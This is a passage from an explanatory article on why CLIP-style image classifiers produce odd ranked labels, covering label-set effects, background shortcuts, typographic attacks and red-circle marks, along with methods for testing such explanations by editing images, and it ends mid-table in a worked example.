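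*Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect while keeping the images fixed. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 classified CIFAR-100's insect pictures with 81.2% accuracy when the list contained only the five insect classes, but with 57.0% accuracy when the dataset's other 95 labels were added. Averaged over the stages of a growing list, the loss was 21 points for medium-sized mammals but only about half a point for flowers. New labels can lower accuracy this much because the differences in similarity are small. The correct label's similarity exceeded that of the best wrong label by a median of just 0.005. With similarities scaled by 100, a gap of that size makes the correct label only 1.6 times as probable as the wrong one.

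A few well-chosen labels can lower accuracy more than a hundred ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues searched the nouns in WordNet for the three that would lower CIFAR-10 accuracy the most. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" (the horse family) lowered it by 52.7 percentage points. They suspect that CLIP handles abstract words poorly. But some of these labels also fit the pictures, since horses are equidae and every CIFAR-10 image is a small, coarse bitmap. Such answers count as errors because the dataset allows only one correct name per picture.

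### Fixed lists and open vocabularies

Someone who doesn't know what to look for could use every noun in WordNet as a label. This would include associations that a short list leaves out, but it can also push them down the ranking. For the mug with a pizzeria's logo, "mug", "coffee mug", "cup", "teacup" and "beaker" could take the first five places and leave "pizza" sixth. A short list with "mug" and "pizza" would rank "pizza" second. Grouping near-synonyms and keeping only the highest-ranked one from each group would make the long list easier to read. A long list is also more likely to include labels that score high for almost any image. Even a long list of single nouns lacks labels that describe two things together, such as "a mug with a logo".

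*Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) describes NOVIC, a system that generates a noun from a CLIP model's image vector instead of ranking a list of candidate labels. The paper reports prediction scores of up to 87.5% and describes the output as free of label biases. No user narrows the options, but the developers' choice of training text still affects the answer, because NOVIC learned from 92 million text examples to always name the object. For a mug with a pizzeria's logo, the ideal answer under this training is "mug", which would conceal any influence of the logo.

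When the model ranks labels for one image, each label's rank depends on which other labels are included. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) instead takes one word at a time from a large collection of terms and finds the 100 FairFace images closest to it, so adding or removing other words can't change the result. If the images are balanced across seven race categories, each category should supply about 14 of the 100. A much larger share for one category suggests an association with the word. The user still has to think of the word, and the method returns 100 faces even if none of them is a good match.

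## Shortcuts other than written words

Embedded text often acts as a shortcut, a cue that appears with a class in the training data but is not part of what defines the class. Backgrounds, marks drawn on a picture, people beside an object and the tint of a photograph can also be shortcuts. These are harder to identify than words, because a user can search an image for writing but has no list of the other cues that might have influenced the model.

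### When a background is a shortcut

A blurred white shape is more likely to be a polar bear on snow than on a lawn, so the background is a legitimate cue when the animal's appearance leaves the answer open. It becomes a shortcut when it outweighs clear evidence from the animal itself, as when a model mislabels a polar bear in full view because it is standing on grass. The boundary isn't sharp, and it depends on how clear the picture is and which pictures the user plans to classify.

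Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, measured the effect of the background in photographs where the animal should be easy to see. They collected pictures from the wildlife site iNaturalist, removed those where the animal was hidden or small, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. An OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M classified the pictures using all 1,000 ImageNet names. The team kept the 45 animals for which accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs with the easier background and 5,926 with the harder one. These are five of the animals.

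| Animal | Easier background | Accuracy | Harder background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice bear (polar bear) | snow | 97.62% | grass | 70.91% |
| black swan | water | 93.63% | earth | 68.87% |
| flamingo | water | 79.70% | sky | 55.45% |
| vulture | sky | 87.76% | tree | 41.84% |
| dung beetle | earth | 56.92% | hand | 17.02% |

Some of these differences may come from the bird's pose rather than the background, since a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. But pose is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs lost less accuracy on the same pictures.

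The selection procedure also exaggerates the effect for the model used to choose the pictures. Its accuracy over all 45 animals fell by 30 points, from 67.13% to 36.95%. The other 20 CLIP models in the results lost between 9 and 24 points, which is a fairer estimate. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data generally lost less. A ViT-L/14 lost 16.0 points when trained on LAION-2B and 9.4 when trained on the filtered DataComp-1B collection.

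Waterbirds, an older dataset, avoids the problem of pose by pasting cut-out birds onto pictures of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

### Labels that share the setting

*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports a test in which CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs. It correctly identified only about 42% of the spiders on a beach, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The beach apparently made CLIP more likely to answer "crab", but a ranked list of only two labels could not show why.

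A longer list of predictions might show that the model is responding to the background. A beach raises the image's similarity to any label that the model associates with beaches, even if the thing the label names isn't in the picture. The invented figures below divide each similarity into a part due to the animal and a part due to the beach, although a real model gives only the total.

| Label (invented) | From the animal | From the beach | Total | Probability at s = 100 |
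|---|---|---|---|---|
| crab | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 65.7% |
| spider | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 24.2% |
| seashore | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 8.9% |
| scorpion | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1.2% |

Crab and scorpion match the animal equally well here, and only the beach puts crab 0.04 ahead. "Seashore" is weak evidence of a shortcut because the picture does show a seashore. Labels such as "starfish", "sandal" and "bucket" would be better evidence if none of those things were in the picture, because these objects don't look like a spider or like each other and share only the place where people photograph them.

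This pattern will not appear in every case. If grass makes the model rank "brown bear" above "ice bear", the list will look like an ordinary confusion between two bears. The accuracies in CounterAnimal can't show how often that happens, because they don't include which wrong labels the model chose.

### A red circle around a person

The setting that labels share can also be a kind of publication. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, found that drawing a red circle on a picture directs CLIP towards the area inside it. For example, circling a bird's beak makes the picture more similar to a text about the beak. They also found an unwanted effect on pictures of people.

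In one test, CLIP compared a photograph of a man and a woman with four texts, which completed "This is an image of a" with "woman", "man", "missing person" or "suspected murderer". When one of the two was circled, CLIP ranked the circled person's gender higher, but the scores for "missing person" and "suspected murderer" also tended to rise.

That example used a single photograph, so Shtedritski and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,000 computer-generated faces and 1,352 people cropped from COCO photographs. They used three groups of labels: criminal ("criminal", "thief", "suspicious person"), neutral ("man", "woman", "person") and positive (such as "honest man"). The table shows the share of images for which a criminal label ranked first.

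| OpenAI model | Generated faces, plain | Generated faces, circled | COCO people, plain | COCO people, circled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 63.9% | 80.9% | 29.8% | 47.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 57.9% | 67.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.2% | 62.9% | 23.9% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 14.8% | 29.5% | 22.9% | 46.9% |
| RN50x16 | 52.9% | 47.7% | 43.0% | 46.9% |

The circle raised the rate by 10 to 32 points for every vision transformer. The exception was RN50x16, a ResNet, whose rate rose slightly for photographs and fell for generated faces. The rates without a circle are already high, and they depend on the competing labels, as in the FairFace tests. The change in rate when the circle is added is more informative because the labels stay the same.

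Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training images included missing-person reports, police footage and similar material in which someone had marked a person. They searched about six million images from YFCC15M, a public collection they describe as part of OpenAI's training data. They used a classifier to select the 10,000 images most likely to contain drawn marks, then checked those by hand. Only 70 (about 0.001% of the images searched) had such marks, and 44% of those contained red circles. One caption they reproduce mentions a man carrying a gun, but another reads only "Pirate Ship". The search therefore confirms that CLIP's training images included red circles, but it doesn't show that the circles usually appeared in images related to crime.

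The test also included no pictures with a blue circle or a red square, so any drawn mark might have the same effect. When the team used marks to point at parts of birds, circles of other colours worked nearly as well as red ones.

The labels "missing person" and "suspected murderer" describe very different people, and neither group has a typical appearance. If a model ranks both high for a portrait, the most likely reason is that such portraits appear in the same kind of news report. Like the gendered occupations that CLIP assigned to members of Congress, these labels reflect the text that accompanies similar pictures in the training data and are not evidence about the person shown.

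### Neurons shared by yachts and cars

Some odd labels may have no visible connection to the picture. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how single neurons in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 influence the image vector. A neuron in a vision transformer has little direct effect on this vector. Most of its effect passes through later attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the picture. The paper calls this indirect contribution the second-order effect.

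For each neuron, the effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. It also pointed in nearly the same direction each time, and only its strength varied. If r is the neuron's direction and x its strength for an image, its contribution to the score gap between two labels with text vectors t_i and t_j is roughly proportional to

x · r·(t_i − t_j)

A neuron therefore raises every label whose text vector lies close to r, whatever the labels mean.

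Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron's direction by finding a few texts whose vectors approximately add up to it. For one neuron, the leading words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". They regard such concepts as unrelated, but the neuron also matched descriptions of a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit. Wealth may therefore be a partial theme, though it would not explain "cirrus". This neuron could raise the rank of "yacht" for a photograph of a convertible on a dry road.

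To check that the overlaps cause errors, the team tried to produce pictures of one thing that the model would classify as another. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP would label "deer", they took the 100 neurons most relevant to the choice between "dog" and "deer" and collected the words linked to them, leaving out synonyms of "deer". A language model used the words to write descriptions of scenes with a dog, and an image generator drew the scenes. On average, CLIP labeled 22.7 of 100 pictures "deer", compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, such as ships mistaken for cars, between 5.3 and 8.0 of 100 pictures got the intended wrong label, compared with at most 1.3 for random neurons.

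Shared neurons predict some confusions that would otherwise look senseless. But most of the pictures the team designed to fool the model failed to do so, even though it had only two labels to choose from. When an ordinary photograph gets a strange label, it makes sense to check for writing, an ambiguous name, a shared setting and a label that scores high for everything before concluding that a shared neuron is the cause.

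### Tracing a prediction to its components

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched systematically for unexpected cues. They trained a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites the image encoder's output as a sum of a few components chosen from a dictionary of 30,000. Many components correspond to something recognisable, such as clip art or a car maker's logo. They then carried out the search in four steps.

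1. Measure how much each component contributes to the similarity between an image and a class name. If a_j is the strength of component j and y the similarity, its relevance is the amount by which y would fall if a_j were zero. The team approximated this as R_j ≈ a_j · ∂y/∂a_j, which avoids recalculating y for every component.
2. For each class, record the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of a component's relevance over images that belong to the class.
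3. Find images from other classes that nevertheless score high on the class name, and calculate z = (R_j − μ_j)/σ_j for each component.
4. Flag components with z above 3 and inspect their images by hand.

For the label "crane", for example, pictures of the bird show which components normally contribute to the score. If a component for construction machinery contributes far more than usual to another picture's score, the search flags it.

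Dreyer and colleagues used the method on a ViT-B/16 and found 76 failures from ambiguous names, 78 from compound names, 21 from writing in the image and 57 from spurious correlations, which are shortcuts such as a typical background. They tested several models on these cases with two measures. The "spurious AUC" is the probability that a random image of the class scores higher on the class name than a random misleading image from the flagged cases. The "valid AUC" replaces the misleading image with a random image from the other ImageNet classes. Both are 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Both measures compare different images on one label, whereas a ranked list compares different labels for one image, so a low spurious AUC doesn't mean that the label always comes first.

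The team also measured how the wording of the labels changed the spurious AUC, starting from a short class name without a template.

| Cause of the failure | With templates | With a fuller class name | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous name | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound name | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the image | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

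The standard errors are about 0.03 for ambiguous names and 0.03 to 0.04 for writing, so the smaller gains in those rows are uncertain. The last row shows more clearly that better wording did not help with spurious correlations, as expected if their cause is in the image. An odd label that still ranks high after rewording and with all writing hidden could therefore come from either a shortcut or visual resemblance. Distinguishing the two requires changing the image, for example by replacing the background.

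Dreyer and colleagues also compared zero-shot scores with linear probes on the same models. The zero-shot scores were more robust to spurious correlations but less robust to ambiguous names and to writing in the image. A linear probe doesn't use class names, so ambiguous ones can't mislead it, but it picks up whatever else the photographs under each label have in common. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) similarly found that training a linear probe for CLIP on ImageNet significantly reduced robustness to spurious cues.

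Which kind of model seems more robust depends partly on which model's shortcuts the test contains. The comparison above is biased against the linear probes, because they learned from ImageNet pictures and the misleading images for spurious correlations include 50 artefacts that earlier researchers had found in ImageNet. CounterAnimal has the opposite bias. Wang and colleagues chose its pictures using a CLIP-style model's failures, and ImageNet classifiers did better on them.

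### Right answers for the wrong reason

A shortcut that favours the correct label may leave nothing odd in the ranked list, as with Fort's "FROG" sticker on a picture of a frog. For a photo of a polar bear on snow, "ice bear" comes first, and any other Arctic labels below it look like sensible alternatives. The list would look much the same if the model had relied mainly on the snow.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 on pictures of loggerheads, a species of sea turtle. The model classified 84.6% of them correctly, but only 30.8% after the researchers added random noise to a background feature. Noise can disturb a model in other ways too, so the drop may overstate how much the model relied on the background. The correct top labels gave no sign that the background might matter.

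Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for it in several image encoders in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). Their method, BiLRP, takes two images that a model represents as similar and divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. The accuracies below come from trained classifiers, not zero-shot classification.

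One test used PubMedCLIP, a medical CLIP-style model, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The scans came from a large collection without COVID-19 cases and a smaller, more varied one that included them. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. This figure concealed a problem: it correctly classified every scan from the large collection, but wrongly labeled 40% of the COVID-free scans in the smaller one as COVID-19. BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-19 scans to text-like annotations, which can distinguish one source of scans from another without containing any medical information.

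Kauffmann and colleagues found that a logo in the corner contributed to the similarity that the original CLIP computed between two pictures of garbage trucks. Adding a logo to every picture lowered a classifier's accuracy on eight kinds of truck from 85.0% to 80.5%. CLIP's similarities between pictures of fish depended on the faces of people in the photographs rather than on the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame such effects more on the training method than on the data, arguing that text and faces help a model match images with captions. That is plausible for text and faces, but the CounterAnimal results suggest that the data matters considerably for backgrounds, since the ViT-L/14 trained on filtered data lost much less accuracy.

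A helpful shortcut is even harder to find when there are few labels. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear probe on WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for skin lesions, to separate melanoma from everything else. A component that responds to a red tint favoured "non-melanoma". Making the images redder lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. Someone who tested only non-melanomas would have seen an improvement. With two classes, there was also no third label that could have hinted at the colour.

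The team then retrained the classifier on image vectors shifted at random along the direction for redness, so that redness predicted the diagnosis less reliably. After this, reddening the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21.

*From What to How* finds its outliers among images that score high on the wrong label, so it can miss a cue that has only helped the model choose the right label. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) works from the model's weights and needs no images. It describes in words 4,096 directions in the last four layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations. Switching off the directions rated 3 or higher made the model more robust on Waterbirds. The ratings identify directions that carry background information, but they do not show whether the model relied on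 one of them for a particular picture. Switching them off also removes the background as a clue in pictures where it is legitimate, as with the blurred white shape on snow.

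## Whether a wrong top label shows what the model has recognised

A model can reach a correct top label through a shortcut, and a wrong top label is just as easy to over-interpret. When CLIP ranks "iPod" first for an apple with a paper label reading "iPod", the ranking does not by itself show that the model has mistaken the apple for an iPod.

1. The model ranks "iPod" first for a picture of an apple bearing the word "iPod".
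2. The label that the model ranks first is what it takes the object to be.
3. Therefore, the model takes the apple for an iPod.

The experiment establishes only the first premise. The second is an assumption about what a ranking means, and CLIP's training gives little reason to accept it. The model learned to match whole images with captions, so it scores "a photo of an iPod" by how well that caption fits the whole picture, without singling out one object to name.

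### Shah's objection and Branwen's reply

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, questioned the second premise in his Alignment Newsletter in 2021. He pointed out that the experiment makes the model complete a caption such as "an image of ???" with a single ImageNet class, and no ImageNet class describes an apple with a note on it. He thought it quite possible that CLIP represented both the apple and the note and still ranked "iPod" above "Granny Smith", though he didn't claim that it did. He therefore considered "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod" too strong a claim for the evidence at the time.

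The writer Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that the problem had "already been solved" and that CLIP "does know the difference". He thought it was to the model's credit that it could read the word at all. He linked to a Twitter thread by Noa Nabeshima and a YouTube video in which better-worded labels greatly reduced the errors. Shah accepted this evidence and wrote in the next issue of the newsletter that the demonstrations showed CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. His summary doesn't list the labels or give the number of pictures, so it doesn't show how large or general the improvement was.

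### Labels that name both things

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same remedy in more detail. Given a picture of a cat with the word "dog" printed on it, and only the labels "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat", CLIP was misled by the word. Cheng and colleagues then added "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it", the same sentence about a dog, and "an image of the word" followed by "dog" or "cat". With these options, CLIP chose the correct description. They conclude that the image encoder extracts complete information and that the original labels caused the error.

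Cheng and colleagues support this with heat maps showing which parts of the picture matter most for each label's score. Labels containing "cat" highlighted the cat's face, and labels containing "dog" highlighted the printed word. The image vector stays the same whichever labels the user adds, although they describe this result as the text guiding the image encoder's attention. The maps do suggest that the cat and the word both contribute to that vector.

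They also observe that the chatbot LLaVA could to some extent distinguish what the picture shows from the writing in it. This is weaker evidence about zero-shot classification, which uses one vector for the whole picture, because LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch.

The successful label is the only one of the six that contains both "cat" and "dog", so a model that detected both concepts but did not process how the sentence relates them would select it too, even without understanding the scene.

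A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the vector of a compound label were just the sum of the vectors of its two nouns, scaled back to length one. If the image has similarities a and b with the two nouns, and the nouns have a similarity of ρ with each other, then the compound label's similarity to the image is

(a + b) / √(2 + 2ρ)

With a = 0.24 for "apple", b = 0.27 for "iPod" and ρ = 0.6, this comes to 0.285, higher than the score of either noun alone. The sum is the same in either order, so the compound vector doesn't record which noun is the object and which is the writing.

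| Label (invented) | Similarity | Probability at s = 100 | With the swapped label added |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.240 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| iPod | 0.270 | 18.1% | 10.0% |
| apple with a note saying "iPod" | 0.285 | 81.0% | 44.8% |
| iPod with a note saying "apple" | 0.285 | – | 44.8% |

Without the last label, the correct description gets 81%, which looks like a success. The calculation shows that a compound label can rank first even if the model doesn't distinguish the object from the note. CLIP may not work this way, because real text vectors are more complicated than a sum of nouns.

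### Swapping the roles

The last row of the table is the control missing from the demonstration. If the ranking reflects which thing is the apple and which is the note, the correct description should score clearly higher than "an iPod with a note saying 'apple'". If the two labels score about the same, the compound label probably won because it named both things.

One photograph isn't enough for this test, because one of the two sentences might score higher with almost any image, as "fig" does among the ImageNet labels. A second photograph, of an iPod with a note reading "apple", solves this problem. Let v₁ and v₂ be the vectors of the apple and iPod photographs, and t₁ and t₂ the vectors of their correct descriptions. Then calculate

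D = (v₁·t₁ − v₁·t₂) − (v₂·t₁ − v₂·t₂)

Any general advantage of t₁ over t₂ adds the same amount to both brackets and cancels out. A value of D clearly above zero across many pairs of objects would be evidence that the model matches the roles as well as the words. However, the same result could also occur if the text encoder gives more weight to the first noun in a sentence and the image vector gives more weight to the object than to the writing. Repeating the test with "a note saying 'iPod' on an apple", which reverses the order of the nouns but keeps their roles, would check for that.

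Published results on other kinds of pictures suggest that D will be small. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* repeats a test from Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in which the model must choose between a correct caption and one with the descriptions swapped. For an orange square and a blue triangle, the wrong caption would be "a blue square and an orange triangle". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on computer-generated shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time on two sets of computer-generated animals.

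A note and an apple look less alike than two coloured shapes, so CLIP might do better with them. But words that specify a role haven't worked reliably with text in images either. CLIP failed Goh and colleagues' Stroop test even though the template referred to the ink colour. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used the template "text of {}" to make CLIP name the word written on a picture, but the written word came first only 39.32% of the time, averaged over six sets of attacked images. For a picture of eggs with the word "eraser", the top label was "text of egg", so the object can interfere even when the label refers to the writing.

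A successful compound label is good evidence that CLIP responds to both the apple and the word, which is part of what Shah had suggested. But it doesn't show whether the model can identify which is the object and which is the written word, so Branwen's claim that CLIP "does know the difference" needs more support.

### What the image vector retains

The image vector may contain information that never affects the top label. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) drew a random word or a nonsense string on photographs from ImageNet. This lowered zero-shot accuracy from 56.72% to 33.04%. They then used the vectors of the altered photographs to search about 20,000 images for the closest match. For real words, the search found the same photograph without the writing 90% of the time, and a plain picture of the written word 99% of the time.

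The vector therefore still held information about the photograph, even where the writing changed the top label. A search can find the same photograph by its background or colours, so this test alone doesn't show that information about the object survived.

Materzyńska and colleagues tested more directly whether CLIP recognises the object. They trained two linear projections, which are matrices that convert CLIP's vectors into shorter ones. The "forget to spell" projection moves the vector for a photograph with writing closer to the vector for the same photograph without it, and further from the vector for the written word. The "learn to spell" projection does the reverse. In a test on 180 new photographs of 20 objects, each carrying one of eight misleading words, CLIP identified the object correctly 49.4% of the time with the original vectors and 77.2% with the "forget to spell" projection.

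A fixed matrix can't add information about a particular picture, so the extra correct answers must have come from information about the objects that was already in the original vectors. But the same projection also lowered accuracy from 56.72% to 50.37% on ImageNet photographs without added text, so it discarded some useful visual information along with the spelling.

A method that doesn't change the image vector gives even clearer evidence. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) learned an artificial word to insert before every class name. In a comparison by Wang, Yang and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading written labels from 47.42% to 64.52%, while average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell only from 61.59% to 60.91%. Every class name receives the same prefix, so the correct label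 can't rank first by also naming the written word, as a compound label can. At least some of the wrong top labels for these photographs therefore came from the text vectors used for the comparison, not from a lack of information about the object.

### Comparing a picture with its mirror image

*CLIP in Mirror* introduces MirrorCLIP, a method that separates writing from objects without any training. It relies on mirroring, which leaves a dog looking like a dog but usually makes writing unreadable. On ten datasets, the similarity between a picture's vector and that of its mirror image averaged 0.985 without added text and 0.823 with it.

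The method then compares each number x in the original picture's vector with the number x′ at the same position in the mirrored picture's vector.

| Signs of x and x′ | Value in the text vector | Value in the visual vector |
|---|---|---|
| different | x | x′ |
| the same | x − x′ | x + x′ |

Numbers in the vector that change sign are treated as mainly due to writing. They made up 6.8% of the vector for ordinary pictures and 24.3% for pictures with added text. Subtraction cancels much of what the two pictures share, leaving a text vector that mostly represents the writing, while addition reinforces the shared visual content.

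With the new text vector, recognition of the written word rose from 39.32% to 73.95%. With the visual vector, recognition of the object rose from 47.42% to 68.69% on the three collections of real photographs. Both vectors draw on a second image, though, so these gains don't measure what the original vector contained. For objects, much of the gain may come from making the word unreadable. Across 13 attacked datasets, the mirrored picture's vector alone gave 55.97% accuracy, compared with 54.38% for MirrorCLIP's visual vector and 37.56% for the original.

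A simpler version of the method is more informative about the original vector. It keeps the original numbers wherever the sign changes and sets the rest to zero. On the real photographs, this raised recognition of the written word from 36.38% to 61.03%. The mirrored picture still determines which numbers to keep, and that choice may carry some information about the word. But the result suggests that the original vector often contained enough information to identify the word when a direct comparison with the labels failed.

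### Information about which thing is which

None of these methods tests whether the vector records roles, such as which thing is the object and which is the writing. The linear probes in the *Bag-of-Words* paper come closer, but they test colours and other attributes rather than writing. Their accuracy from the image vectors was 95% to 99% on two-object scenes with combinations of object and attribute absent from their training data. On the same three datasets, CLIP's choice between correct and swapped captions was close to chance.

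As a check, the researchers trained encoders to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders' image vectors reached 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP and 12% or 25% for guessing. Since a probe can extract part of the answer from encoders that had no training in linking attributes to objects, 66% is a better baseline than guessing, and the evidence for CLIP is the 30-point difference.

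The same paper also trained a linear transformation of the text vectors, which made CLIP better at choosing between correct and swapped captions. The image vectors did not change, so they must have already contained usable information about which attribute belonged to which object. This doesn't show whether they also record that "iPod" is on the note and the apple is the object, but probes trained on photographs like the apple and iPod pair could.

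### Pictures with two correct labels

Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022), in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, are less optimistic about what the image vector contains. They collected photographs with labels for the main object, an action or the visible text, and compared each image vector with two correct labels. One picture, for example, could correctly be labelled "building", "stand" or "note". If the image vector represented everything equally well, one might expect the two scores to be close.

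Objects and text were almost even overall, with the object label ranked first in 50.28% of cases. But on most individual images, the model strongly favoured one over the other. Which one it favoured was hard to predict, and small writing sometimes beat a large object. Menon and colleagues call this task bias and regard typographic attacks as a special case of it. They argue that when the encoder has focused on one task, the vector may lack the information needed for another.

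A strong preference for one label doesn't establish what the model has recognised, because at a scale of 100, a similarity gap of only 0.03 between two correct labels gives one 95% and the other 5%. One of the labels may also score higher with images in general. The results with learned projections and prefixes show that a vector can favour the written word and still contain enough information to identify the object.

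Menon and colleagues' results show how hard it is to bring that information out with ordinary wording. They added a phrase such as "this is a photo of text that reads" to every label to indicate the intended task. Phrases that specified text made the text label win more often, but phrases that specified objects made the object label win less often, by 9.22% against text and 37.5% against actions. A carefully worded template may therefore fail to direct the model to the task its user intended.

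Changing the input to the image encoder was more successful. A learned border one pixel wide made the object label score higher than the text label in 92.04% of cases, and a different border did the reverse in 82.94%. The encoder can evidently produce vectors that favour either answer. But each border changes the image vector, so this doesn't show that the original vector contained both answers.

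Object labels can also beat text labels more often without CLIP recognising objects much better. When CLIP had to choose among many object names, the one-pixel border raised its accuracy from 20.5% to 37.3%. A five-pixel border, which made object labels beat text labels even more often, raised it only to 20.8%. Menon and colleagues suggest that the wider border made the pictures too unlike CLIP's training data. Another possibility is that it favoured words that sound like object names, whether or not they fitted the picture.

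### Which conclusions the list supports

The ranked list for the apple with the note directly shows that, with these labels and this template, the model scores the text about an iPod as a better match for the picture than the text about a Granny Smith.

The list can also be evidence of what the image vector contains, but mainly when related labels appear. In the list for the meerkat, "weasel", "hamster" and "mongoose" appear below "iPod", which suggests that the vector still contained something about the animal. Their absence wouldn't have shown that this information was missing, because Azuma and Matsui's prefix recovered correct answers from unchanged image vectors.

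Showing that the model distinguishes the object from the writing requires stronger evidence. The list must include labels that swap the two roles, such as "an apple with a note saying iPod" and "an iPod with a note saying apple", and the correct label must rank first for a photograph of each. A list with "iPod" at the top supports neither "CLIP thinks the apple is an iPod" nor "CLIP knows it is an apple with a note on it". Shah's original caution was therefore better supported than his later correction, which treated success with reworded labels as proof that CLIP could tell the apple from the note.

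## How to test an explanation suggested by the ranked list

The lower-ranked labels can suggest why a model made a mistake, but several causes often fit the same list. For the coffee mug labelled "pizza", the model may have responded to the word on the logo, the logo's colours or a café in the background. Editing the picture should give different results depending on the cause, so a user can test these explanations without access to the model's internals. Researchers with that access can also switch off parts of the image encoder and measure how the scores change.

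### The procedure

1. Save the similarity of every label in the label set, along with the model's name, the scale and the templates. A label that looks irrelevant at first may be useful later as a comparison.
2. Group the high-ranking labels by what they share, such as a meaning, a spelling, a shape or a setting.
3. Write down each possible cause, the change it predicts and the result that would count against it.
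4. Edit the picture to remove one possible cause and leave the rest alone.
5. Edit the labels, for example by describing the odd class in words that don't appear in the picture.
6. Compare the results with the unedited picture and with an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of it.
7. Repeat the test on many pictures chosen by a fixed rule.

People tend to skip step 3. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) criticises research on the inner workings of neural networks for rarely stating which outcome would support a hypothesis and which would refute it. For example, "The model is influenced by the logo" is too vague to refute. A refutable version is "Erasing the letters will lower 'pizza' relative to 'umbrella' by more than an equal edit elsewhere on the mug."

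### Edits that test for embedded text

Each of these edits separates the written word from something that usually comes with it.

| Edit | If the odd label stays high | If the odd label falls |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the word with a patch | The model doesn't need the word to produce the label | Something under the patch matters, or the patch itself disturbed the model |
| Put the same patch elsewhere | The patch alone doesn't lower the label | Any patch lowers the label, so covering the word proves little |
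| Erase the letters and leave a blank note or logo | The note or the rest of the scene is enough | The letters matter |
| Replace the word with a nonsense string | Any lettering is enough | The particular word matters |
| Replace the word with a different class name | The original word isn't the cause | The word matters, especially if the new word's label rises |
| Mirror the writing | The ink's colour and rough shape are enough, or the word is still legible | The letters have to be the right way round |

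Of these tests, replacing the word with a different class name gives the most convincing result, because the explanation then predicts that a specific new label will rise. Many kinds of damage to a picture could lower "pizza" in the ranking, but few would also raise "guitar". Mirroring, which MirrorCLIP also uses, keeps all the ink but works poorly for words such as "MOM" that read the same in a mirror.

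The patch needs a control because covering part of a picture can change the answer by itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that convolutional networks, such as ResNets, can predict the wrong class when a small part of a picture is masked, whichever part it is. In one of its examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 labelled masked pictures of a flatworm "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". The grid of blank squares looked something like a crossword. A small vision transformer kept the original label or gave another reasonable one. A patch could therefore remove one group of odd labels from a ranked list and introduce another.

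Filling the area with realistic content makes the edit less conspicuous, but *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns that this can introduce its own artefacts. With a vision transformer, a programmer can instead leave out the patches that contain the word. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends this over painting over the word. Leaving out the patches removes everything in them, though, so the test can't separate the effect of the letters from that of the paper behind them.

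### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. The mug stands in a café and has a round logo with the word "PIZZA". "Umbrella" is a comparison label unrelated to the mug, the café or any of the words used. The last two columns give the log-odds at a scale of 100.

| Version of the picture (invented) | pizza | coffee mug | umbrella | pizza over coffee mug | pizza over umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
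| Unedited | 0.270 | 0.245 | 0.180 | +2.5 | +9.0 |
| Equal patch elsewhere on the mug | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.179 | +2.7 | +8.9 |
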